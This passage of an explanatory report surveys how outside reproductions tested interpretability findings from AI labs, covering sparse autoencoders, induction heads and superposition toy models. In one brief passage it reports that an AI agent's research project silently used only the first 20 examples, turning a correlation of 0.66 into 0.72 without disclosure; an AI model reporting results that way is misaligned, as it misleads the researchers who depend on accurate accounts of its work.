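# How independent reproductions and open releases tested AI labs' interpretability claims

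## What the labs published, and what it means to reproduce it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that analyzes a neural network's internal activity to work out how it produces its output. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, compare this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The comparison is apt because engineers design only the training process. Training sets the network's billions of numbers, and the engineers rarely know what any given number does.

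Much of the best-known interpretability work comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind also contributing. A large part of it concerns models whose internals outsiders could not examine. Other researchers therefore rebuilt the methods on models they could examine, and labs sometimes released tools or trained components that made this easier. Some of the original claims held up better than others.

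### Inside a transformer

A language model takes a text and predicts what comes next. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which these vectors pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96 of them. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part, and each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it:

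h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is a token's vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of attention and f(l) is the output of the MLP. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Given "The capital city of France is", a competent model puts most of the probability on "Paris".

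Because each layer only adds, the vector at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no computation itself, but a late layer can read what a much earlier one added.

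Attention moves information between tokens. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head scores that token and all earlier ones for relevance, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of information from those positions to the current token's stream. A model without attention could predict the next token only from the current one, which is enough to continue "Barack" with "Obama" but not to continue most sentences.

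The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on each token separately. It expands the vector, often to four times its length, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry, and shrinks the result back to the original length. The entries of the expanded vector are the neurons. In their university course notes, *Formulation* (2024), Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii treat neurons as pattern detectors. The better the incoming vector matches a neuron's pattern, the more of its output vector the neuron adds to the stream. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues (2021) mostly left them out because they had made so little progress in understanding them, and called this a major weakness of their work.

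### Features, and how to test them

Taking a network apart neuron by neuron fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Attention heads have the same problem, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). Many researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that researchers take to stand for one concept, and it can involve many neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap, which works as long as only a few features are active at a time.

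Researchers can look for a feature with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations (the values its components take while it processes a text). They might record the activations x for a few thousand sentences, half of them true and half false, then fit a vector w and a constant b so that w·x + b is positive for the true sentences and negative for the false ones. If the probe also sorts new sentences correctly, the activations carry the information in a simple form, but the model may not use it. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call mistaking this correlation for causation the typical pitfall of probing, and advise a causal test afterwards.

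One such test is ablation, in which the researcher switches off part of the model and looks at what gets worse. The crudest version sets a component's activation to zero, but the component may never have taken that value in training, so the damage may come from the unfamiliar value rather than from the loss of the component. Rai and colleagues describe replacing the activation with either the component's average over many texts or its value on some other text. The average can also be a value the component never takes. For example, if the component's values are spread evenly around a circle, their average lies at the centre. Bricken and colleagues ablate a feature by subtracting its direction, multiplied by its current strength, from the activation vector and then running the rest of the model.

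Steering instead adds a chosen direction d to the activation, so that x becomes x + αd for some strength α. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (August 2025) give a simple example. When asked its age, Claude Haiku 3.5 normally answers that it is an AI made by Anthropic. When the researchers steered it with a single child-related feature, it answered "I'm 5 years old!" This is good evidence that the direction can affect what the model writes, but weaker evidence about what the direction does without steering.

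### The sparse autoencoder

A probe can find only a concept that someone has thought of beforehand. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, proposes features without such a list. It is a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector x as a few active features out of many. In the version of Bricken and colleagues it has an encoder, a decoder and a loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

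f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m), averaged over all training vectors

The encoder turns x into m feature activations f. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so most features can be fully off. The decoder approximates x as a sum of feature directions, which are the columns of W_d, each of length one. Researchers call the full set of learned features a dictionary. Training also sets W_e, b_e and b_d. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them.

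Take a layer with two neurons and a dictionary of three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let b_d and b_e be zero, λ be 0.1, and the rows of W_e be (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the layer's activation is x = (3, 4), multiplying W_e by x gives −1, −2 and 5. ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction with a loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The first two features, with strengths 3 and 4, would also reconstruct x perfectly, but with a loss of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Training therefore favours the description that uses one feature. It also favours strengths slightly below those needed for a perfect reconstruction, because lowering the 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by 0.005.

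Real dictionaries are much larger. Bricken and colleagues worked on a layer of 512 neurons, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on about 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. The loss doesn't measure whether a feature stands for anything, so people or other models have to judge that afterwards. Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had looked for an easily measured sign of success and found none that satisfied them. Two teams can therefore train SAEs that score equally well and still disagree about what they have found.

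### The Transformer Circuits Thread

Anthropic publishes much of this research on its website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which opened in December 2021. The site was modeled on a series of articles in the online journal *Distill* about an image-recognition network. The team explains on the site's home page that it would previously have submitted its work to *Distill*, but the journal had gone on hiatus, so it simply makes web pages. It wanted the articles to be interactive, and readers of *Towards Monosemanticity* can click through thousands of features and see the texts that activate each one. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) was delighted that two of Anthropic's papers that March were web pages with interactive diagrams rather than PDFs.

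The format has no journal editor or referees. Instead, some articles carry a "Comments & Replications" section, where outside researchers respond or the authors add corrections. Bricken and colleagues invited comments from people they had already discussed their early results with, a friendlier group than a journal would choose. Even so, one of them, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, sent in a replication on a different model.

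The first articles studied toy transformers, and later ones studied Anthropic's commercial models, whose weights are secret. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automatic relay of the site's announcements, lists studies of Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in April 2026. It also lists 19 short collections called "Circuits Updates", nominally monthly, from May 2023 to June 2026. These open with a request that readers treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague shares for a few minutes at a lab meeting. The June 2026 issue still includes this request (Anthropic, *Circuits Updates*, 2026). Failing to reproduce a result from one of these collections counts less against the lab than failing to reproduce the main result of a full article.

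### What outsiders lacked, and what they used

In 2021 Anthropic's researchers did most of their interpretability work through an internal tool. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that a user gave the tool the storage path of any model the company had trained and could then read or change activations at named points inside the model, even if it was too large for one computer. The tool could also run millions of texts through a model and keep the ones that activated each neuron most. It was only about 1,000 lines of code, but it depended so closely on Anthropic's infrastructure that the team offered to discuss it with other labs instead of sharing the code.

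Outsiders had no such access. Claude's public interface returns text, and without the weights nobody can record the model's activations, ablate a head or steer the model. Without the training code, nobody can train the same model again. Anthropic's stored activations were also unavailable, so anyone who wanted to train an SAE had to generate perhaps billions of vectors from another model. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an SAE with 100 features per neuron, on a layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters, and thought that training it might cost more than training the model under study. However, they trained their own small transformer on the Pile, a public collection of text, to make their experiments easier to reproduce.

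Academic conferences set conditions that an article on a company's own website doesn't have to meet. One example is the checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which appears in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025). Under it, authors may limit access to a closed model when necessary, but other researchers should still have some path to reproducing or verifying the results.

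The usual way round was an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and inspect. EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server and later became a non-profit research institute, assembled the Pile and trained two of the families that researchers have used most:

- GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) has up to 1.5 billion parameters and is small enough for modest hardware.
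- GPT-Neo (EleutherAI, 2021) is an open imitation of GPT-3 with up to 2.7 billion parameters.
- Pythia (EleutherAI, 2023) is a suite of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with snapshots from throughout their training.
- Gemma is Google DeepMind's open-weight family, from 2024 onwards.
- Llama is Meta's, and it includes much larger models.
- Qwen is Alibaba's, in many sizes.

The open substitutes for the labs' private models have grown. Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse features, has announced additions for Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released code that applies one of the company's methods to open-weight models. The SAEs in Anthropic's June 2026 note come from Qwen-2.5-7B, so outsiders can at least start from the same model.

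### Four kinds of reproduction, three verdicts

The terminology for reproducing results is unsettled. The Association for Computing Machinery defines "reproducibility" as a different team getting the same result with the same set-up, and "replicability" as a different team getting it with a different set-up, according to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023). *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023) reports that the Association previously had the two definitions the other way round and switched them to match other sciences. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) notes that machine-learning researchers have tended to use the two words interchangeably. For simplicity, this report uses "reproduction" for every attempt by other people to obtain a published result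 again, and names the kinds of reproduction by what those people did.

A rerun uses the original code, model and data to check whether the published code produces the published numbers. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) checked 30 pieces of interpretability research, ten with code by human researchers and twenty by AI agents, and found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90% of them. The code that Gandikota and colleagues released in 2024 lacked the scripts for two of their reported experiments. In one agent's project, a correlation of 0.66 came out as 0.72 because the agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so.

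Rerunning code cannot catch a mistake in the code itself. After publishing *A Mathematical Framework*, Elhage and colleagues found one in their own library. The library measured how strongly one attention head builds on another by computing the size of a product of matrices, and it changed the order of multiplication to save time. This is harmless for some quantities but not for this one, since two matrices can multiply to zero in one order and to something else in the other. As a result, one diagram left out several connections between heads, and anyone who reran the code would have reproduced the error.

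A re-implementation follows the published method with newly written code, and might well have exposed that bug. But a failed re-implementation is hard to interpret. For example, the SAE recipe of Bricken and colleagues includes resetting inactive features at four fixed points in training, and they support many such details with intuition and anecdote instead of rigorous tests. Someone who leaves out one of these details and gets a poor dictionary has learned little about the original claim.

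In a transfer test, researchers apply the method to a different model. Outsiders had no access to Claude's internals, so they have had to check claims about them this way. Success is important evidence because it shows that the finding does not depend on one company's model. Failure does little to weaken the original claim, since the second model may be smaller or have been trained differently. People also disagree about how much of a finding has to carry over. In the study by Bai and colleagues, some of the automated checks tested only whether early layers played a similar role in a new model, which the human judges considered insufficient.

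The last kind is the null control, which applies the same method where the claimed effect should be absent, such as in a network with random weights. Bricken and colleagues ran one on their own work. They had Claude explain each feature and then use the explanation to predict where the feature would be active. Features from a randomised transformer got a higher median score than features from the trained one, largely because many of them responded to a single token and were therefore trivial to explain. Human ratings favoured the trained network. A good automated score alone is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the network has learned. A null control can expose this kind of flaw in a measure without establishing what any particular feature does.

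One piece of work often combines several kinds of reproduction. Nanda's replication was both a re-implementation and a transfer test, because it used new code and a different model. Many reproductions are informal. Lan and colleagues point out that much of the useful checking in this field is in blog posts, forum threads and chat servers, where it is easy to miss and sometimes at risk of deletion.

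A claim is confirmed if it held as stated, qualified if it held within narrower limits, and not supported if people looked for the effect and did not find it. Suppose a lab reports that language models have a feature for sarcasm and that steering with it makes them sarcastic. If outsiders find the feature and the steering effect in every open model they try, the claim is confirmed for those models. If they find the feature everywhere but steering works only in the larger models, the claim is qualified. If they find no such feature, the claim is not supported, though the lab may still be right about its own model. Real disputes often end somewhere between confirmed and not supported. Lan and colleagues describe one such dispute. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), both in peer-reviewed papers, gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network.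 Wu and colleagues (2025) then showed that each explanation was partly correct and that differences in method had made the two impossible to compare.

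## Induction heads: found in every model checked, but not shown to explain most in-context learning

A language model can pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights, an ability researchers call in-context learning. For example, given a few English words with their French translations and then one more English word, it will often supply the French. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues found that some attention heads in small transformers perform a simple form of in-context learning. These heads, which they named induction heads, continue a sequence the way the same sequence continued earlier in the text.

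Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (March 2022) that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Outside researchers have since found induction heads in every standard language model they have checked, but they have had much less success confirming that the heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

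### How an induction head works

Take a text that contains "green parrot" and, some sentences later, "green" again. In general form this is [A][B]…[A], and the model should now predict [B]. Two attention heads in different layers do this together:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every token to the one just before it and copies information about that token into the current token's residual stream. The stream at "parrot" now also records that "green" came before.
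2. In a later layer, when the model reaches the second "green", the induction head compares this token with the records at all earlier positions. The position of "parrot" matches, so the head attends to it.
3. The induction head copies what it finds there to the output, which raises the score of "parrot" as the next token.

A head computes how much one position attends to another from the vectors at those two positions only. Without the record from the first step, the vector at "parrot" would contain nothing connecting it with "green", which is why a one-layer model cannot form an induction head. The procedure works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

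Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour, because tracing the weights is much harder in large models. They fed a model a sequence of random tokens, repeated once, so that it couldn't rely on grammar or familiar phrases. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's output score (copying). Most later researchers measure only prefix matching. For 50 random tokens repeated once, they average the head's attention from token 51 to token 2, from token 52 to token 3, and so on. A head that always puts all its attention on the right token scores 1.

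Heads that pass this test can work by different mechanisms. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second one, in which the earlier head passes on the position of the previous "green" and the induction head attends to the token right after it.

### Three claims of different strength

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Their first claim was that induction heads exist in all of them except the ordinary one-layer models.

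The second was that the heads form suddenly. To measure in-context learning, the team compared the model's loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so lower is better. Early in training the difference was below 0.15. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it rose to about 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The induction heads appeared during the same period, when there was also a bump in the overall training curve.

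The third claim was that the heads cause most of the improvement. Because the two could share a common cause, the team ran experiments that intervened on the models. In one, they changed the architecture so that each position automatically carried some information about the previous token, which makes induction possible with a single layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. The team also ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads.

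"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations on its large models, because the compute required grows faster than model size. The evidence for those models is the shared timing of induction-head formation and improvement in in-context learning, and some striking examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the random-token test and also matched words across English, French and German. Another gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right category, so at "January bird" it attended mostly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird".

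The article grades its own evidence:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues also described a rival explanation, in which a model may be learning the general ability to combine heads from different layers during this window. Induction heads would then be one of several results of that ability, and the others might matter more in a large model. The team had at most 15 snapshots of each large model's training, so even the match in timing was only approximate for those models.

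### The replications printed with the article

Anthropic invited outside researchers who were already studying induction heads to comment, and printed two replications below the article.

Adam Scherlis reported on work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, with two-layer attention-only transformers. To test the description of the two heads, the researchers replaced a head's attention scores with the scores it would have if it did exactly what the theory describes. They then compared the rise in loss with the rise from ablating the head. For example, if ablation raises the loss by 0.10 and the idealised scores raise it by only 0.035, the idealised version has recovered 65% of the difference.

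Redwood found that the textbook description of the previous-token head recovered 99% of what the head contributed. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the first token of the text and to exact [A][B]…[A] matches) recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens, [A][B][C]…[A][B], recovered another 10%, which left about a quarter unexplained. Looser matching may account for part of this gap, since Scherlis also found that the induction head's copying extended to words of similar meaning.

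Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, looked for induction heads in models that Anthropic had not trained. Using the article's behavioural definition and computing power from EleutherAI, Lieberum found candidates in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onwards. One was head 20 of layer 21 in the largest GPT-2. In that head, when the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* was repeated, nearly every token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first.

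Together, the two replications confirmed that induction heads exist outside Anthropic's models and work broadly as described. Neither tested whether the heads account for most in-context learning.

### How and when the heads form

Academic researchers Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied the sudden change in training more closely in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on a small artificial task. Each example showed two labelled images, then a third image from the same class as one of them for the model to label. The labels changed at random between examples, so memorising them didn't help. The model first learned only to choose one of the two labels shown, which gave 50% accuracy. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

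To find out why this happens so abruptly, the team fixed parts of the computation at their correct values from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. They identified three parts: passing on the previous token, matching, and copying the label to the output. When the team supplied the whole matching operation, including the previous-token step, the model learned copying gradually. The abruptness therefore probably arises because some parts are of little use until the others are in place. The model also learned matching later when the data had more image classes, and copying later when it had more labels.

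The second layer of their model had eight heads. The strongest induction head alone solved about 98% of the examples, and so did the other seven together without it. Ablating any one of those seven had almost no effect, although several could do much of the task on their own. Ablating heads one at a time, as Olsson and colleagues did, can therefore make a useful head look unimportant.

EleutherAI's Pythia suite is the best public record of how ordinary language models train. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens, using 154 snapshots of each. In most of the models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, regardless of model size. This agrees well with Anthropic's window, but the timing is imprecise because the relevant snapshots are at about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion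 tokens. Later in training, individual heads often lost their function and others took it over, while the overall procedure for the task stayed much the same, so a head identified as an induction head in a finished model may have done something else earlier.

All Pythia models share one training set-up, which turns out to matter. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the number of texts per training step (B) and the length of each text in tokens (C). They found that the number of training tokens at which the heads begin to form is approximately

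N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

This gives about 21 million tokens with 16 texts of 128 tokens per step, and about 400 million with 512 texts of 1,024 tokens. Predictions correlated with observations at 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. The results confirm that induction heads form suddenly, but the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is specific to certain training set-ups.

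Aoyama and colleagues also found that the heads did not form on natural text when the model saw 16 tokens or fewer at a time, or when too few of the texts contained a repeated pair of tokens. These experiments support Lieberum's earlier guess that the minimum context length depends on how useful induction is for the data. Lieberum had seen induction appear on artificial data with a context of only four tokens.

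### Two meanings of in-context learning

The third claim depends on what in-context learning means. Olsson and colleagues used the term for the fall in a model's loss as a text goes on. Most other researchers mean few-shot learning, in which the model sees a handful of worked examples and then has to answer a new one correctly. Olsson and colleagues discussed both meanings and chose the first as more general, but conceded that it does not isolate any particular behaviour. Loss can easily fall without few-shot learning. In a novel, for example, names and phrases recur, so late tokens are easier to predict than early ones even though nobody has set the model a task.

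Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested few-shot accuracy directly in two open-weight models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked all heads by prefix matching and replaced the output of the top 1% or 3% with its average. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers. One task was to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they did not. Guessing gives 50%. With ten examples in the prompt, accuracy changed as follows:

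| Heads ablated | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 1% by prefix matching | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Random 1% | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Top 3% by prefix matching | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Random 3% | 79.7% | 84.1% |

The result mostly carried over to ordinary language tasks. In Llama-3-8B, ablating the top 1% of heads removed 63.8% of the benefit that examples gave in judging whether a sentence was subjective, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On one hate-speech dataset, ablating induction heads had no more effect than ablating random ones. On the artificial tasks, Crosbie and Shutova also tested leaving the heads in place and blocking only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens. Doing this to the top 1% of Llama's heads reduced accuracy on the letter task to 65.3%, nearly as low as ablation did.

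This seems to strongly support the third claim, and in larger models than Anthropic had ablated. However, *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes another kind of head, which carries a compact representation of the task. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model cannot copy "Cairo" from the prompt, so it needs a representation of something like "name the capital". To find these heads, researchers record each head's average output on prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, and insert the recorded output. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head helps to carry the task representation. In the open-weight model GPT-J, several such heads did not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

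Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which encode the task, in 12 open-weight models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads on each measure did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. But the two scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically scored around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating the strongest induction heads may therefore also remove some function-vector heads.

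Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations but left the top function-vector heads intact. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered few-shot accuracy only slightly, about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. By contrast, Olsson and colleagues' measure, the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though less clearly so as models grew.

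Crosbie and Shutova did not separate the two kinds of head, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Their blocking experiment doesn't settle it, because on the letter tasks they blocked attention to labels, colons and line breaks, and the heads in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* also attend most strongly to the answers in the examples. The choice of task may matter too, since a head can help produce "Foo" and "Bar" by copying them from the prompt, but can't do this for "Cairo".

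Induction heads could still matter indirectly. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, but none had become induction heads later. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction helps function-vector heads develop, and suggested testing this by removing induction during training.

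*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) compared two models of 1 billion parameters trained on the same text. One received no training signal at tokens it could have predicted by repeating an earlier pair, which made up 31.7% of the total. At the end of training, its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the normal model's. Excluding the same number of tokens at random had no such effect. After 5,000 steps, a model trained with random exclusions repeated sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the one trained without the repeated pairs.

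The altered model was nearly as good at few-shot learning as the normal one, averaging 19.5% against 20.6% on 34 tasks that required the model to generate its answer. When the researchers also kept the correct answer from appearing among the examples by chance, the altered model did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%. Function-vector heads still developed in the altered model, but the abrupt phase of training disappeared. Few-shot learning therefore does not require a strong burst of copying first. It may still require weak induction heads, since the altered model had some. The main comparison used only one training run per condition, although a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

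The same experiment exposed a weakness in the original measure. The altered model's falling-loss score got worse during training, even as the model learned the few-shot tasks. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying could not predict, the normal model's score no longer rose suddenly. The measure mostly tracks copying, so heads selected for their ability to copy were bound to do well on it.

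The third claim holds only with qualifications under Olsson and colleagues' own definition. Induction heads account for nearly all in-context learning in small attention-only models and clearly contribute in larger ones, but nobody has shown that they account for most of it there. The claim is not supported for few-shot learning in models above 1 billion parameters. Induction heads may also depend on other components to follow complicated patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies, in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, a separate group of heads that track which context a token belongs to. Ablating those heads made the induction heads worse at learning from the prompt.

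The more modest version of the claim has become the standard account. The case study of induction heads in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents the two-head circuit and its sudden emergence as established. It cites the ablations as causal evidence for the attention-only model.

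## Superposition: the toy model was confirmed, its reach into real networks is disputed

Six months after the article on induction heads, Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which presented a theory of features and tested it on tiny networks built for the purpose. These networks used superposition, meaning they stored more features than they had dimensions. Several outside groups reproduced this result from an early draft. The article also suggested that superposition is why neurons in real networks are hard to interpret. That is still a hypothesis, and in late 2026 several researchers published evidence against it.

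### The toy model

The data are lists of n made-up numbers, each standing for the strength of one feature. A feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a high S means that features are sparse (rarely active). The network compresses the list x into a shorter list h of m numbers, then tries to reconstruct x:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

loss = I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ)², summed over the training data

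Column i of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants that the network also learns. The researchers choose the importance I of each feature.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension (n = 2, m = 1). The network can drop the second feature by setting W = [1, 0], so that h = x₁. It can also store both features with opposite signs by setting W = [1, −1], so that h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h then stands for feature 1 and a negative h for feature 2. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and its applications, work through a version in which each feature is either 0 or 1 and b is zero:

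| True features | Output if feature 2 is dropped | Output if both share the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0), wrong | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0), wrong | (0, 0), wrong twice |

Let p be the probability that a feature is active. Dropping feature 2 gives an error of 1 whenever that feature is active, so the average loss is p. Sharing produces an error of 2, but only when both features are active, so the average loss is 2p². Sharing is better whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.05 its loss is a tenth as large (0.005 against 0.05). If feature 2 is only a tenth as important as feature 1, the losses become 0.1p and 1.1p², and sharing is better only when p is below 1/11.

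This works only with the ReLU. A linear network would reconstruct (1, 0) as (1, −1), wrongly giving feature 2 a value of −1, which the ReLU sets to zero. Three features can fit into two dimensions the same way if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active with strength t, the other two are reconstructed as −t/2, which the ReLU also sets to zero. If all three are equally active, they cancel out, and the output is the same as if none were active.

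Training alone produced these solutions. With 20 features and five dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that a linear network always kept the five most important features. The ReLU network did the same when features were always active, but it stored more of them as they became sparser, at first in pairs with opposite signs. For the two-feature case, the team trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance and plotted which solution they reached. The resulting phase diagram had fairly sharp borders between networks that ignored the second feature, networks that stored both features in the one dimension, and networks that stored only the second.

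With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. The team thought this pattern might be too elegant to occur outside the toy model.

In another version, the compressed layer had its own ReLU, which made its entries behave like neurons. Each neuron stood for one feature when features were dense, but neurons responded to several when features were sparse. Similar networks could also compute with overlapping features. The team trained 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Without superposition, each feature needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features.

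### Reproduced with very little fuss

The replications printed below the article are unusually thorough. According to a note by Elhage and colleagues, the outside researchers wrote their own code from the description in an early draft rather than rerunning the original code.

Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reproduced all the plots in the sections on basic results and phase diagrams, and one plot on geometry. Sachan also found that the phase diagrams look quite different with activation functions other than ReLU. The existence of superposition therefore held up, but the exact conditions for it depend on the choice of activation function.

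Tom McGrath of DeepMind reproduced the first two of those sections and then solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the constants b. His solution included a regime that the Anthropic team had missed. When features are often active and both matter, the network may give them the same sign, with W close to [1/√2, 1/√2], and output their average for both. If both features are always active, this has an expected squared error of 1/12, compared with 1/3 for dropping one feature. Much of that advantage comes from leaving out b, because with b, a network that drops a feature can output that feature's mean instead of zero, which also gives 1/12.

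Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced plots from three sections, including the one on geometry, "with very little fuss". Spencer Becker-Kahn of the Future of Humanity Institute reproduced some of the main graphs. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, reproduced the basic results and the whole section on networks with neurons, and reported identical findings. Adam Jermyn and Evan Hubinger, working with one of the article's authors, reproduced several results and then found ways to train toy networks in which each neuron represented one feature, in some cases with no apparent loss of performance.

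None of these comments mentions the absolute-value experiment. In spring 2024, another reader reproduced every plot in the article, including those from that experiment, and published the notebook as *Toy Models of Superposition – Code Companion*.

The experiments were easy to reproduce because they need nothing that only Anthropic had. A few lines of code generate the data. The network with 20 features and five dimensions has 120 parameters, and the one with 400 features has 12,400. Most importantly, the features are known in advance, so nobody has to judge whether a direction is meaningful. The main difficulty is that very small networks often get stuck in poor solutions, so for some plots Anthropic trained 1,000 networks and showed the one with the lowest loss.

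The claim that toy networks use superposition is confirmed. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, credits the toy model with prompting the effort to separate features in real models. Most of that effort went into sparse autoencoders.

### From toy networks to real ones

Nobody knows a real network's features beforehand, so the best support *Toy Models of Superposition* could offer for superposition in real networks was that its toy networks resembled them in four ways. Both have polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Both can have readable and polysemantic neurons in the same layer. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that early interpretability researchers studied closely, later layers contain more polysemantic neurons, as the toy model would predict if those layers detect rarer things. For a similar reason, the toy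 model would predict very polysemantic neurons in the first MLP layer of a language model, and the team had seen them there.

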